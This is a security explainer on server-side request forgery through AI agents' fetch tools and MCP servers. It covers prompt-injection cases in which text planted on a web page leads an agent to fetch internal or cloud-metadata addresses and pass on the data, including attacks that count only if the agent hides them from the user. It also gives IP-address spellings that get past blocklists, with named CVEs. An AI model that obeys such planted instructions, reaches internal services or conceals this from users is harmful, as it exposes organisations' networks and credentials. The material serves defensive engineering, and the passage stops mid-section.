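# Validating URLs and other inputs at AI tool gateways: why blocklists fail and what full-recognition parsing offers

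## How an agent's fetch tool can be turned on its own network

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools, which are programs that do things a model cannot do by writing text. With a fetch tool, the model supplies a web address, and a program retrieves whatever is there and returns the text to the model. That program runs on a machine inside a network, often a company's or a cloud provider's, and can usually reach other machines there that outsiders cannot. Anyone who can influence the address may be able to reach those machines through the tool. Security engineers call this weakness server-side request forgery (SSRF), and it is older than language models. Its entry in MITRE's standard public catalogue of software weaknesses, *CWE-918*, dates from 2013 and now lists AI products among those where the flaw is often prevalent.

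The usual defence is to check the address before sending the request, and many tools compare it with a list of forbidden addresses. In another approach, language-theoretic security (LangSec), a program checks that its whole input matches a defined grammar before acting on any part of it. Either check can run in the tool itself or in a gateway, a component between the agent and its tools that inspects calls and allows, changes or refuses them.

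### One tool call, from request to reply

Many agents reach their tools over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside software. Anthropic reported in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) that MCP's software kits passed 400 million downloads a month in 2026. In the MCP *Specification* (2025), the host is the application the user sees, clients inside the host handle connections, and servers offer the tools.

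Suppose an employee asks a company assistant to summarise a supplier's terms of sale. The employee controls the wording of that request. The host adds its own instructions and a description of each available tool, then sends everything to the model. Each description includes an input schema, which sets out the names, types and constraints of the tool's parameters (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, *When MCP Servers Attack*, 2025).

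The model then decides whether to call a tool and writes the arguments. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes this design as "model-controlled": the model can invoke tools automatically, going by its context and the user's prompt. The client wraps the model's choice in a message, which looks like this with the routine fields left out:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
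    "name": "fetch",
    "arguments": { "url": "https://supplier.example/terms" }
  }
}
```

From here until the reply, ordinary software handles the message. If the organisation runs a gateway, the message passes through it, and the organisation's administrators control the gateway's rules. The July 2026 revision of the protocol makes some of the gateway's inspection easier. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, a gateway can now route traffic by a header that names the method, which previously required deep packet inspection. A server can also mark a parameter so that the client copies its value into a header.

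The tool server receives the call, extracts the URL and passes it to an HTTP client, the library that makes web requests. The server's author controls that code, and whoever deploys it controls which machine it runs on. Zhao and colleagues distinguish local servers, which run on the same machine as the host, from remote ones, which run elsewhere. Wherever the model runs, the server's location determines whose network is at risk. A local fetch tool can reach whatever the employee's laptop can reach, while a remote one exposes its operator's network.

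The request finally reaches the supplier's web server, whose owner controls the reply. The tool server returns the reply to the client, which passes it to the model.

### Why an honest user does not make the argument safe

Prompt injection is an attack in which a model follows instructions contained in text it was only supposed to process. In the indirect form, the attacker has no access to the agent and leaves the text where the agent will read it, in a web page, an email or a document. For instance, the supplier's page could include a line telling AI assistants to fetch a second address and report what they find.

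In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes prompt injection to the lack of a boundary between instructions and data in language models. A database can enforce that boundary, but a model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix this, and he advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

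*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. All 13 were vulnerable, with attacks succeeding in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and up to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates don't measure how often attacks happen in practice. The contestants saw the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to provoke. Real attackers seldom know that much, and the paper treats its rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

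The models in that competition date from 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes it as the company's most robust model yet on an external benchmark for indirect injection. But *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark that includes older and smaller models, counted 19.6% of attack runs as compromised when a language model judged them, and 15.4% under a simpler automatic check. The rate depends a good deal on the model and the test. Even at 0.5%, though, an attacker succeeds about once in 200 attempts, and planting text on a web page takes very little effort.

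Even when the user is honest, a tool server therefore cannot assume that an argument reflects what the user wants. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft with no formal standing, states that servers must treat every tool parameter as untrusted. The call may not even come from a model, because a server that a website exposes over MCP is a web API that accepts requests from any client that can send them (PortSwigger, *MCP server vulnerabilities*). MCP requires servers to "validate all tool inputs", but the developer of a fetch tool must work out what a valid URL is.

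### From a URL to a connection

A URL packs several decisions into one string. Take `https://ana@files.example.com:8443/reports/q3.pdf`:

| Part | In the example | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | `https` | The protocol. `http` and `https` fetch from web servers; `file` reads from the machine's own disk |
| User information | `ana` | An optional user name, sometimes with a password, ending at the `@` |
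| Host | `files.example.com` | The machine to contact, as a name or an IP address |
| Port | `8443` | The service on that machine. The defaults are 80 for `http` and 443 for `https` |
| Path | `/reports/q3.pdf` | The item to request from that service |

The host is the part of a URL that matters most for SSRF, but a host name does not show where a connection will go, because computers connect to numerical IP addresses. An IPv4 address has 32 bits and is usually written as four decimal numbers, such as `192.0.2.10`. An IPv6 address has 128 bits and is written in hexadecimal. If the URL contains an IP address instead of a name (an IP literal), the client can use it directly. Otherwise the client sends the name to a resolver, which looks it up in the Domain Name System (DNS) and gets back one or more addresses. The client then connects to one of these and sends its request.

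The owner of a domain decides what DNS returns for the names under it, and DNS does not stop the owner from publishing a private network address for a public name. The owner can also change the answer between lookups, which is the basis of an attack called DNS rebinding.

A redirect can change the destination again. Instead of a page, a web server may return a status code in the 300s and a `Location` header containing another URL. Many HTTP clients automatically parse the new URL, resolve its host and connect, repeating this until they get an ordinary reply or reach a limit. The operator of the first site, not the caller, chooses the next URL, which may be on a different host.

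### What server-side request forgery reaches

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a server send a request to a destination the server's owner did not intend. MITRE describes a server that fetches a URL it received from an upstream component without doing enough to ensure that the request goes to the expected destination. With a fetch tool, the agent is the upstream component that supplies the URL.

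The attacker gains the server's position in the network. A firewall that blocks outsiders does not stop a request that starts inside the network. A University of Wisconsin textbook chapter, *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* (2026), adds that internal services may have no authentication, because their operators assume that no outsider can reach them. If a service requires credentials, the server may supply its own automatically.

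The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists the usual targets of attacks that exploit an MCP client's retrieval of login settings. A fetch tool on the same machine could reach the same targets.

Loopback addresses lead back to the machine itself. In IPv4 they are all the addresses beginning with 127, written `127.0.0.0/8`, where `/8` means that only the first eight bits are fixed. In IPv6 the loopback address is `::1`. Databases and administration panels may accept connections only from loopback addresses. Private networks use the ranges `10.0.0.0/8`, `172.16.0.0/12` and `192.168.0.0/16`, which any organisation may use internally and the public internet does not route.

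The third target is the metadata service, an internal cloud address that gives a machine its settings and often its credentials. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, it answers at `169.254.169.254`, in a range that works only on the local network link. It is the most valuable of the three targets because those credentials can give access to other parts of the cloud account. The textbook chapter describes the 2019 breach of the bank Capital One, in which an attacker got past a misconfigured firewall and made a service behind it request security credentials from Amazon's metadata service. The attacker used those credentials to reach further systems, and the breach exposed the data of over 100 million people.

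That case involved no AI, but an agent can make the same flaw worse. In a conventional web application, the attacker sees the stolen data only if the application sends it back, as the image-fetching service in MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* does. Otherwise, the attacker has to infer what is inside the network from status codes and response times. An agent's tool result goes straight into the model's context for the model to use. If the attacker is the person chatting with the agent, the agent's answer may contain the data. A stranger who planted text on a web page can include an instruction for the model to pass the data on in a later tool call, for instance by email.

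Failed requests can also help an attacker. The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients give tool errors to the model so that it can adjust its arguments and try again. This helps the model correct a mistyped date, but it also helps an attacker map a network by trial and error. The protocol also recommends that a person be able to deny any call, but they cannot tell from a host name which address it resolves to. The agent's final response may not reveal the attack either. In most of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's response to the user concealed it.

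Such attacks also happen outside competitions. MITRE lists an LLM integration framework in which prompt injection could force the service to retrieve data from any URL, and an LLM toolkit that fetched images from arbitrary URLs. Attackers used the toolkit's flaw in April 2026 to scan for open ports.

### Blocklists, allowlists and a naive guard

MITRE recommends an allowlist, which accepts only the items on it, wherever the developer knows the legitimate destinations in advance. Its corrected sample code accepts exactly two complete URLs. For software that must connect to arbitrary addresses, MITRE suggests a blocklist, which refuses only the items on it, and rates its effectiveness as moderate. MITRE acknowledges that attackers can often get around a blocklist, but says it "might be the strongest option available".

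That concession explains why blocklists are so tempting for fetch tools. A tool that reads only a company's own documentation can manage with a short allowlist. A tool whose purpose is to read any page on the web cannot, and its author is likely to write something like this:

```
1  BLOCKED  = ["localhost", "127.0.0.1", "169.254.169.254"]
2  PREFIXES = ["10.", "192.168."]
3
4  function guarded_fetch(url):
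5      host = parse(url).host
6      if host in BLOCKED or host starts with any of PREFIXES:
7          return "refused"
8      return http_get(url)        // follows redirects
```

This naive guard stops the most obvious attack, refusing `http://169.254.169.254/` at line 7. It is incomplete, since covering the private range `172.16.0.0/12` would take sixteen more prefixes, from `172.16.` to `172.31.`. It also refuses a harmless public site called `10.example.com`, because line 6 compares text without checking whether the host is an IP address.

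Longer lists would not fix this. The forbidden addresses can be written in other forms that match nothing on lines 1 and 2. A host name controlled by the attacker also matches nothing, even if it resolves to a forbidden address, because `http_get` resolves the name after the check. Line 8 also passes on the original string, which the HTTP client may interpret differently from the parser on line 5. And if a permitted page redirects to the metadata service, the client follows the redirect without repeating the check on line 6.

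## Listing every input that can choose a destination

The naive guard checks one argument of one tool, but other inputs can also determine where a request goes. Published advisories show that many of these inputs don't look like URLs and that some never pass through the model. A developer who wants to guard them all has to list them first. It also helps to know who can choose each value and which program sends the request, since that program's network is the one at risk.

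### Values the model writes

The most obvious input is a tool argument that holds a complete URL, such as the one in mcp-fetch-server, an open-source server that retrieves web pages for agents. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026), a December entry named after the flaw's number in the public CVE catalogue, rates the resulting SSRF 9.2 out of 10 for severity. Version 1.2.0 fixes it, and OffSeq knows of no attacks that used it. The entry places the flaw in two functions, `validateUrl` and `validateResolvedIp`. Judging by those names, the server already checked both the URL and the address it resolves to, so an inventory should record what each check does, as well as whether it exists. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* includes another SSRF case, in Microsoft's document converter MarkItDown.

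Other tools accept only part of an address. A tool might join the argument `customers/42` to the fixed base `https://api.example.com/v1/`, but the argument may still be able to change the host. Under the standard rules for relative URLs, a complete URL supplied in place of the path replaces the base. Concatenating the two strings doesn't guarantee that the host stays fixed either. In *SSRF vs. Developers*, a study of PHP web applications, Wessels, Koch and colleagues (2024) warn that user input placed after a fixed domain can still contain characters that confuse a URL parser.

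Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that a crafted path parameter in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases could send requests to internal endpoints. The article also describes a fix by the database company Weaviate, which restricted its Google module's endpoint settings to Google API hosts. Parameters called `endpoint`, `site` or `region` belong on the list too, because some API clients build host names from them.

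### Values that bypass the model

An HTTP request carries headers, named fields sent alongside its content. The server mcp-atlassian, which connects agents to Atlassian's workplace software, let a request header set the API host it should contact. Pluto Security's *MCPwnfluence* describes this flaw (CVE-2026-27826, severity 8.2) as part of a chain of attacks that let an outsider run code on the server without logging in. A guard that checks only a tool's arguments would have missed the flaw, because the model writes those arguments while the sender of the HTTP request writes the headers.

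Chat messages can also carry URLs, because many chat interfaces let a message include a file part that holds a URL instead of the file itself. Barnes (2026), in *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes*, reports that version 1.0.0 of the Laravel AI SDK, a kit for adding AI features to PHP applications, fetched these URLs without validating them in two of the adapters that connect it to chat interfaces. Laravel has since fixed the flaw. The application's own server made the request, so it would not have passed through a gateway between the agent and its tools. Barnes notes that the advisory had no CVE number when it came out, so a scanner that relies on those numbers might not flag the flaw.

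OpenAPI files are a less visible source of destinations. An OpenAPI file is a machine-readable description of a web API, and some agent frameworks turn each operation in it into a tool. The file lists the base addresses of the API's servers and can also reference other documents by URL, which a program may fetch while loading the file. A third party who writes the file chooses all of these addresses. This entry is based on how the format works, not on a particular attack, and developers should check whether their converter follows remote references.

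A URL can also sit in storage for months before a tool uses it. France's interministerial digital directorate, DINUM, runs an MCP server for the national open-data platform. According to Stanciuc, that server fetched URLs supplied by people who had put data on the platform, until DINUM fixed it. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies a related route in which one tool saves data and another later takes it as input. The second tool's developer may trust its database even though a stranger wrote the record.

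If users can add their own MCP servers, the server address is also an input. OffSeq's *Obot* (2026) records a high-severity SSRF vulnerability through that field in Obot, an open-source platform for managing MCP servers.

### Addresses that arrive during login

OAuth is a standard that lets a person give one program access to an account held elsewhere without sharing the password. An MCP client connecting to a new server often doesn't know where users log in, so it finds out through a process called discovery. The client sends a request, and the server refuses it with status code 401, which means a login is required. The refusal can include the address of a metadata document. The client fetches that document, reads the address of an authorization server from it, and then fetches that server's settings.

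The client has now made two requests to addresses it did not know beforehand, before any tool call has taken place. The MCP server's operator chose the first address, and whoever wrote the metadata document chose the second. Both requests leave from the machine that runs the client, which may be an employee's laptop.

MCP requires the metadata document to be on the same server as the MCP endpoint. The client has to compare the two addresses before it fetches the document. Belt points out in *MCP SSRF via OAuth PRM Discovery* that checking after the fetch is of little use, because an internal service may already have received the request.

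The threat feed CraftedSignal lists CVE-2026-45609, a flaw in a framework called mcp-security, which processed untrusted discovery and metadata URLs without verifying them. The flaw affected installations that had turned on Dynamic Client Registration, a feature that lets client programs register themselves with a login service. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) describes a related flaw in MCP's own Python kit, fixed in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0. There too, a malicious server could redirect the client's exchanges, though the attacker was after login credentials rather than an internal network.

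### A table to fill in

The first three columns below apply to most systems. The last three are for the reader's own tools.

| Input | Who can choose the value | What sends the request | Where we have it | Destinations it needs | What checks it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL argument | The model, and anyone whose text the model has read | Tool server | | | |
| Path or endpoint argument | The same people | Tool server | | | |
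| Request header naming a host | Anyone who can send the server a request | Tool server | | | |
| Address or reference in an OpenAPI file | The file's author | The program that loads the file, or the tools made from it | | | |
| File part with a URL | Anyone who can call the chat endpoint | The application's server | | | |
| Stored URL | Whoever wrote the record | The tool that later reads it | | | |
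| Address of a remote MCP server | Anyone allowed to add a server | The client or management platform | | | |
| OAuth discovery addresses | The MCP server's operator and the metadata document's author | The client | | | |

Redirects and DNS answers have no rows because they only change the destination of a request that one of these inputs has already started. The developer considers them when filling in the last column.

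Tool descriptions are a quick place to start, but they list only the arguments. A more thorough method starts at the code that sends requests and traces each address back to its origin. Wessels and colleagues automated this for PHP, and their results show that a manual search could easily miss some of these requests. Of the 158 routes they found in real applications, 85 ended in `file_get_contents`, which sounds like it only reads files but also accepts web addresses. Another 24 ended in `getimagesize`.

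Third-party libraries contain more of these functions. *ARTEMIS* (Ji, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a PHP detector that also recognises library functions that receive user input or send requests. It found 106 SSRFs, compared with 53 when limited to PHP's built-in functions. An inventory that covers only a team's own code and the language's standard functions could miss a similar share.

### How often web applications leave these inputs unguarded

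The study by Wessels and colleagues is the best available baseline, although it predates most agent tools. In July 2023 the researchers downloaded PHP repositories with at least 26 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Their program, SURFER, looked for paths through the code from a user's input to a function that can send a request. They then read the most suspicious paths by hand.

| Stage | Count |
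|---|---|
| Repositories downloaded | 30,870 |
| Applications SURFER analysed | 27,078 |
| Applications with some flow from user input to a request | 1,040 |
| Projects in which user input could form the start of the URL | 141 |
| Flows in those projects | 237 |
| Flows in real applications | 158 |
| Application flows in which an attacker could choose the host | 104 |

Most of the drop from 237 to 158 comes from 71 flows in hacking tools, such as attack programs and deliberately vulnerable training exercises. The researchers excluded these because they are not evidence about ordinary developers. Of the 158 application flows, 18 were false alarms and in 36 the attacker could not control the domain, leaving 104 vulnerable. The paper's abstract describes the great majority of all 237 flows as vulnerable, but 104 out of 158 is a fairer summary for ordinary software.

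However, only two applications had a sound defence, and both used an allowlist. None of the flows resolved a host name to check its address, a step the naive guard also lacks. The researchers counted 14 broken validations. The search engine LibreX had an allowlist of domains, but its custom code for extracting the domain from a URL could mistake a hostile address for a permitted one. Four flows relied on a WordPress function that was documented as returning output safe for HTTP requests but does nothing to prevent SSRF.

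The researchers found one PHP framework and three HTTP clients or plugins that offered ready-made protection, but only four of the 30,870 repositories used any of them. A maintainer of one of those clients wrote one of the four.

The 141 projects are about 0.5% of the applications this study analysed, which suggests that few PHP projects let a user choose a destination in any way SURFER could detect. Among the projects that do, hardly any have an adequate guard. That second finding is more relevant to agents, because a fetch tool lets its caller choose the destination by design. Applying it to agents is still an inference from PHP websites to tools that other people wrote later, mostly in other languages.

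The 0.5% is probably also too low an estimate of the share of projects with such a flow, because SURFER ran out of time or memory on some very complex applications and the study left out URLs that an application stores first and fetches later. However, the 141 projects include some of the hacking tools.

Ji and colleagues tested 250 PHP applications and found 106 SSRFs. This doesn't mean that 42% of PHP applications have an SSRF, because they chose 55 of the applications after someone had already reported an SSRF in them, and one application can contain several. The other 195 came from a list of self-hosted software and from the WordPress plugin directory. Of the 106 flaws, 71 were already known.

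The remaining 35 flaws were new, and 24 of them received CVE numbers after the developers confirmed them. The language model GPT-4o wrote attacks that succeeded on test servers for 99 of the 106 flaws, and the researchers confirmed the other seven by hand. Their detector, like SURFER, cannot follow a URL through a database, so neither study measures the stored inputs in the table.

### How often agent tools do

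The evidence for agent tools is newer and thinner. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher who signed his Internet-Draft on MCP security as Syed, argued in May 2026 that SSRF in MCP servers was a structural problem. He predicted that, if so, teams that shared no code or owner would all make the same mistake. By October, according to Stanciuc, five organisations had fixed SSRFs that he had reported: Google, JPMorgan Chase, Weaviate, DINUM and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. In each case the server built a request from a URL, path or endpoint without checking where the address resolved.

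The five cases fit Mohiuddin's prediction well. JPMorgan's team had copied its documentation tool from an Amazon project that never fetched a caller's URL, so the flaw did not come from that project. Google's published advisory credits Mohiuddin, but the details of the JPMorgan and Weaviate fixes come from his own account. The five confirmed reports show that large, well-funded security teams can miss this flaw, but estimating how common it is would require knowing how many servers he examined.

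A survey published the same month, *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026), does report how many MCP servers it tested. It used fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for violations. Its tool uses each argument's description to infer what the argument represents, then tries hostile values of that kind. The survey started from 13,875 catalogue records and kept only open-source Python or JavaScript projects with at least ten stars. Of these, 273 servers ran well enough to test, and 118 of them contained a total of 253 confirmed bugs.

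Only seven of the 253 bugs were SSRFs, or just under 3%. Most of the rest were reflected output (115), where a tool returns hostile text without neutralising it; path traversal (64), which exposes files outside the permitted folder; and log injection (58). The seven SSRFs can affect at most seven servers, or 2.6% of those tested. There are good reasons to treat that figure as a minimum, though it looks low beside the PHP results.

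Ananto and colleagues' count of SSRFs may be low partly because many servers dropped out for needing login credentials or an outside service, and servers that talk to outside services are presumably the most likely to have an SSRF. The researchers also merged reports that shared a cause, so 13 SSRF reports from one server became a single bug. Their fuzzer could watch the network connections of Python servers as it ran them, but not those of JavaScript servers. When they switched on every available check, they found five SSRFs in a single JavaScript server that the normal configuration had missed.

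The 253 bugs are therefore poor evidence that agent tools handle URLs safely. Calls that can open a network connection appear in 58% of the Python repositories and 62% of the JavaScript ones, though many of those calls will go to fixed addresses.

Elusive Thoughts (2026), a security blog, repeats a far higher estimate by the vendor BlueRock that 36.7% of more than 7,000 MCP servers have an SSRF weakness. This estimate deserves less weight than the fuzzing results because it is second-hand and comes from a company that sells security products. The two figures may also measure different things. A count of servers that accept a URL without an obvious check would be much higher than a count of flaws that researchers confirmed by running the server.

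## Why a list of forbidden addresses misses other spellings

A fetch tool can check for internal addresses and still connect to them. Since late 2025, researchers have reported SSRFs in several tools that had such a check. In three of the cases below, the attacker only needs to write an internal address in a form the check does not recognise, without a hostile DNS server or a redirect. This works because the checks compared text, while the computer connects to a numeric address that can be written in several accepted ways.

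### One address, several spellings

An IPv4 address is a single 32-bit number, usually written in dotted decimal, which gives the value of each of its four bytes. The private address `10.0.1.2` therefore stands for 10 × 256³ + 0 × 256² + 1 × 256 + 2, or 167,772,418. *Issues in Identifier Comparison for Security Purposes* (Thaler, 2013), an Internet Architecture Board document, lists three other spellings of this address that common networking functions accept, and the plain number is a fifth spelling.

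| Spelling | How to read it |
|---|---|
| `10.0.1.2` | Four bytes in decimal |
| `10.0.258` | The last part covers two bytes: 258 = 1 × 256 + 2 |
| `012.0x102` | `012` is octal for 10, and `0x102` is hexadecimal for 258, covering three bytes |
| `0xA000102` | The whole number in hexadecimal |
| `167772418` | The whole number in decimal |

In the shorter forms, the last part fills the bits the earlier parts leave. The last part of an address with n parts can be any number below 256^(5−n). That limit is 256 for the four-part form and 4,294,967,296 for a single number.

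The naive guard rejects any host that starts with `10.`. If its URL parser returns the host exactly as the caller typed it, the guard blocks the first two spellings in the table and misses the other three.

IPv6 adds more ways to write an address. An IPv6 address consists of eight 16-bit pieces in hexadecimal, separated by colons, and a double colon can replace a run of zeros. An IPv4-mapped IPv6 address carries an IPv4 address in its last 32 bits, after the fixed prefix `::ffff:`. This lets software written for IPv6 handle IPv4 connections, so connecting to `::ffff:10.0.1.2` normally reaches the same machine as connecting to `10.0.1.2`. *URI Generic Syntax* (Berners-Lee, 2005) allows the last 32 bits to be written in either dotted decimal or hexadecimal, so a mapped address can look nothing like the IPv4 address it contains.

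### Why standards and libraries accept them

The same grammar is much stricter about plain IPv4 addresses, which must be four decimal numbers from 0 to 255. Berners-Lee warns that some platforms interpret other forms, and the grammar doesn't reject them. A host that is not an IP address can still be a registered name, and `0xA000102` qualifies because it contains only letters and digits. The grammar leaves the choice of acceptable names to the operating system.

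Operating systems have long accepted alternative spellings of IP addresses. According to *Alternate IPv4 Forms* (2012), a note on URL syntax, many programs parsed the host with an old library function, `inet_aton`, which accepts more than dotted decimal. Thaler distinguishes a "loose" syntax, which includes octal, hexadecimal and shortened addresses, from a "strict" one with four decimal numbers. Official standards include both under nearly the same name. The function `inet_pton` accepts only the strict form, while `getaddrinfo`, which programs commonly use to look up host names, also accepts the loose one. If a guard tests a host with `inet_pton` and the HTTP client then calls `getaddrinfo`, the guard will treat a loosely written address as a name, but the client will treat it as an address.

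Browser developers debated this problem in 2014. Sapin (2014), in *Define IPv4 parsing*, pointed out that the URL Standard, which browsers follow, treated IPv4 addresses as ordinary domain names. He warned that two equivalent URLs could look different and so get past access controls that compare URLs as strings. The standard's editor, Anne van Kesteren, had hoped to forbid the unusual forms because they seemed bad for security, but browsers already accepted them. Some browsers converted them to dotted decimal, and others passed them unchanged to the operating system. Boris Zbarsky noted that looking such strings up only as names would mean writing a new DNS resolver. Van Kesteren instead proposed converting them early so that programs could safely compare the parser's output. He added the conversion to the standard in July 2015.

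The current standard, WHATWG's *URL*, defines an IPv4 address as a 32-bit integer. Its parser records a "validation error" for octal, hexadecimal or missing parts, but still computes the number and writes it in dotted decimal. All five spellings in the table come out as `10.0.1.2`, which the naive guard would catch.

Whether a blocklist misses these spellings therefore depends on the parser that processes the URL before the check. Several of the tools below use Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser and has a parser that follows the URL Standard. A guard in another language may receive the address as originally written. Moving a guard to another language or replacing its URL library can let forbidden addresses through, even if the list stays the same.

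The URL Standard's editors are still finding gaps in it. van Kesteren (2026) reported in July that the parser silently turned some non-ASCII characters, such as circled digits, into ordinary digits and then read the result as an IPv4 address. The parser now records a validation error for these characters, but it still accepts the address. A month earlier, domenic, in *RFC 4291 is not really sufficient to define "valid IPv6-address string"*, had complained that the standard relied on RFC 4291 to define valid IPv6 spellings, although that document has no formal grammar and only explains three forms in prose. The standard now has its own definition. A developer who wrote a pattern a year ago to match every spelling of an address would have been working from an unclear specification.

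### Why the mistake hurts blocklists most

Checks sometimes fail to recognise an address, and the consequences depend on the kind of list. Suppose an allowlist contains `192.0.2.10` and a caller writes the same address in hexadecimal. A text comparison finds no match, so the tool refuses a legitimate request, which annoys the user but leaks no data. If the address is on a blocklist instead, the same failed comparison lets the request through.

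Thaler calls the blocklist result elevation of privilege, meaning that someone gains access they should not have, and considers it far worse than wrongly refusing a request. He adds that the rules for comparing URLs suit allowlists. The designers of those rules took care never to treat two different resources as the same, and accepted that a comparison would sometimes fail to recognize two spellings of one resource. A blocklist needs to recognize every spelling of a forbidden resource, which string comparison under those rules cannot guarantee.

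Thaler recommends comparing identifiers that have only one form, such as binary IP addresses. He calls these identifiers "absolute", meaning that two of them are equal exactly when their bytes are equal. Text that could be either an address or a host name is much harder to compare, because both programs must first agree on which it is.

### A parser that rewrote the address before the check

Version 3.0.1 of auth-fetch-mcp, an MCP server that reads web pages requiring a login, runs every URL through a guard called `assertSafeUrl`, which refuses private and loopback addresses. The developer had considered mapped addresses. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-55211 · Npm · Auth-Fetch-Mcp* (2026) reproduces the guard's IPv6 code. If an address starts with `::ffff:`, the code removes that prefix and passes the rest to `net.isIPv4`, a Node.js function that tests whether a string is an IPv4 address.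 If the rest is an IPv4 address, the code applies the guard's IPv4 rules. Otherwise the code returns `false`, meaning that the address is not private.

This would work if the remaining text were `127.0.0.1`. But the guard takes the host from Node's URL parser, which has already rewritten it. The URL Standard stores an IPv6 address as 16-bit pieces, so the parser packs the four decimal bytes into two pieces. For each pair, it multiplies the first byte by 256 and adds the second:

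- 127 × 256 + 0 = 32,512, which is `7f00` in hexadecimal
- 0 × 256 + 1 = 1, which is `1` in hexadecimal

The parser then writes the address as `::ffff:7f00:1`. The guard strips the `::ffff:` prefix and tests `7f00:1`. Because this is not an IPv4 address, `net.isIPv4` correctly returns `false`, and the guard reaches its last line and also returns `false`. The tool then connects to the machine it runs on, which the guard was meant to prevent.

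The same thing happens with private ranges. For `192.168.1.1`, the pieces are 192 × 256 + 168 = 49,320, or `c0a8`, and 1 × 256 + 1 = 257, or `101`. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-49857*, the last 32 bits are always in hexadecimal by the time an application reads the host from this parser. The developer's branch for mapped addresses could therefore never catch one that arrived in a URL. The URL Standard converts addresses early, which makes unusual IPv4 spellings easier to catch but made mapped addresses harder to catch here.

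The flaw affects two tools, one that returns the page to the model and one that saves the reply to disk. Its severity score of 7.4 out of 10 takes into account that a user has to click a "Capture" button before the first tool returns anything. Positive Technologies argues that the button does not remove the risk, because a prompt injection on a page the agent visits could supply the address. That seems right, since a user who has asked an assistant to read several pages has little reason to refuse one more click.

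Version 3.0.2 fixes the flaw by reversing the arithmetic. It divides each hexadecimal piece by 256 and takes the quotient and remainder as two bytes, so `7f00` becomes 127 and 0, and `1` becomes 0 and 1. The existing IPv4 rules then recognise `127.0.0.1`.

Sources disagree about which version contains the fix. OSV's *CVE-2026-49857* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, names 3.0.1 as the patched version and lists affected versions only up to 3.0.0, yet its description also covers the flaw in 3.0.1's guard. GitLab's *CVE-2026-49857* (2026) lists every version before 3.0.2 as affected, which agrees with SecureLayer7's account of the patch. A scanner that relies on OSV's list could report a vulnerable installation of 3.0.1 as safe.

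GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Auth-Fetch-Mcp package* (2026) also includes an advisory about the same two tools fetching URLs without any validation, so the guard may have been added to fix that.

### Checks that tested the wrong string

Two other fetch servers have similar names but different developers. The first, mcp-fetch by kazuph, has a guard with rules to recognise IPv6 loopback and private addresses. VulnCheck's *mcp-fetch through 1.6.3 Server-Side Request Forgery* explains why these rules never ran on an IPv6 literal in a URL.

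URLs put square brackets around IPv6 addresses because the colons in the address would otherwise look like the start of a port number. The guard passes the host to `net.isIP` with the brackets still on, but that function expects an address without them. It returns zero, meaning the input is not an IP address, so the guard skips its address rules and looks the host up in DNS as a name. No such name exists, so the lookup returns no addresses and the guard reports the URL as safe. The HTTP client then removes the brackets and connects to the address.

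VulnCheck describes a second fault. The function that checks IPv6 addresses has no rule for the `::ffff:` prefix, so a mapped address would pass even if the guard removed the brackets. A proper fix has to correct both faults and should also refuse a host when the lookup fails. That last change would have blocked the attack by itself, but it would also have refused harmless IPv6 literals.

The flaw, CVE-2026-80347, has a severity of 8.7. VulnCheck credits George Chen with finding it. It affects every version of mcp-fetch up to 1.6.3. On 24 November 2026, three months after publication, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-80347* (2026) listed no fixed version and no known attacks. Anyone still running mcp-fetch needs protection outside the tool, such as a firewall rule that stops its process from reaching internal addresses.

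The developer of the other server, mcp-fetch-server, made a simpler mistake. Its guard passed the entire URL to `is_ip_private`, a function that tests whether an IP address belongs to a private range. Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-fetch-server package, versions &lt;1.1.0* (2025) recommends passing the host name instead. A full URL is not an IP address, so the check probably never refused anything, and an attacker would not have needed an unusual spelling. One test with an ordinary private address would have exposed the fault. OSV's *GHSA-8fxj-2g9q-8fjw* (2025) lists all versions up to 1.0.2 as affected by this flaw, CVE-2025-65513, and version 1.1.0 fixed it.

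The December 2026 flaw, CVE-2026-141591, affects versions from 1.1.0 onwards, according to OffSeq, so it dates from the release that fixed the original mistake. The names of the two faulty functions don't show whether another spelling, a DNS answer or something else got past them, so this flaw is weak evidence about encodings. It is better evidence that fixing the one line named in an advisory may leave other faults in the guard. Anyone who upgraded to 1.1.0 in December 2025 needs to upgrade again, to 1.2.0.

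Mapped addresses also bypassed validation in n8n-MCP, a server that connects agents to the workflow program n8n. OSV's *GHSA-56c3-vfp2-5qqj* (2026) describes two validators in the product, only one of which handled IPv6. The product's own web server ran both, so it was largely safe. Applications that embedded n8n-MCP ran only the validator without IPv6 rules, which accepted a mapped form of the metadata service's address. The server also attached the user's n8n API key to each request, so an attacker could collect the key by supplying the address of a machine they controlled. Version 2.47.14 fixes the flaw, CVE-2026-42449.

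### Treating "not recognised" as "safe"

The four failures with a known cause look different in the code, but the table shows how much they have in common.

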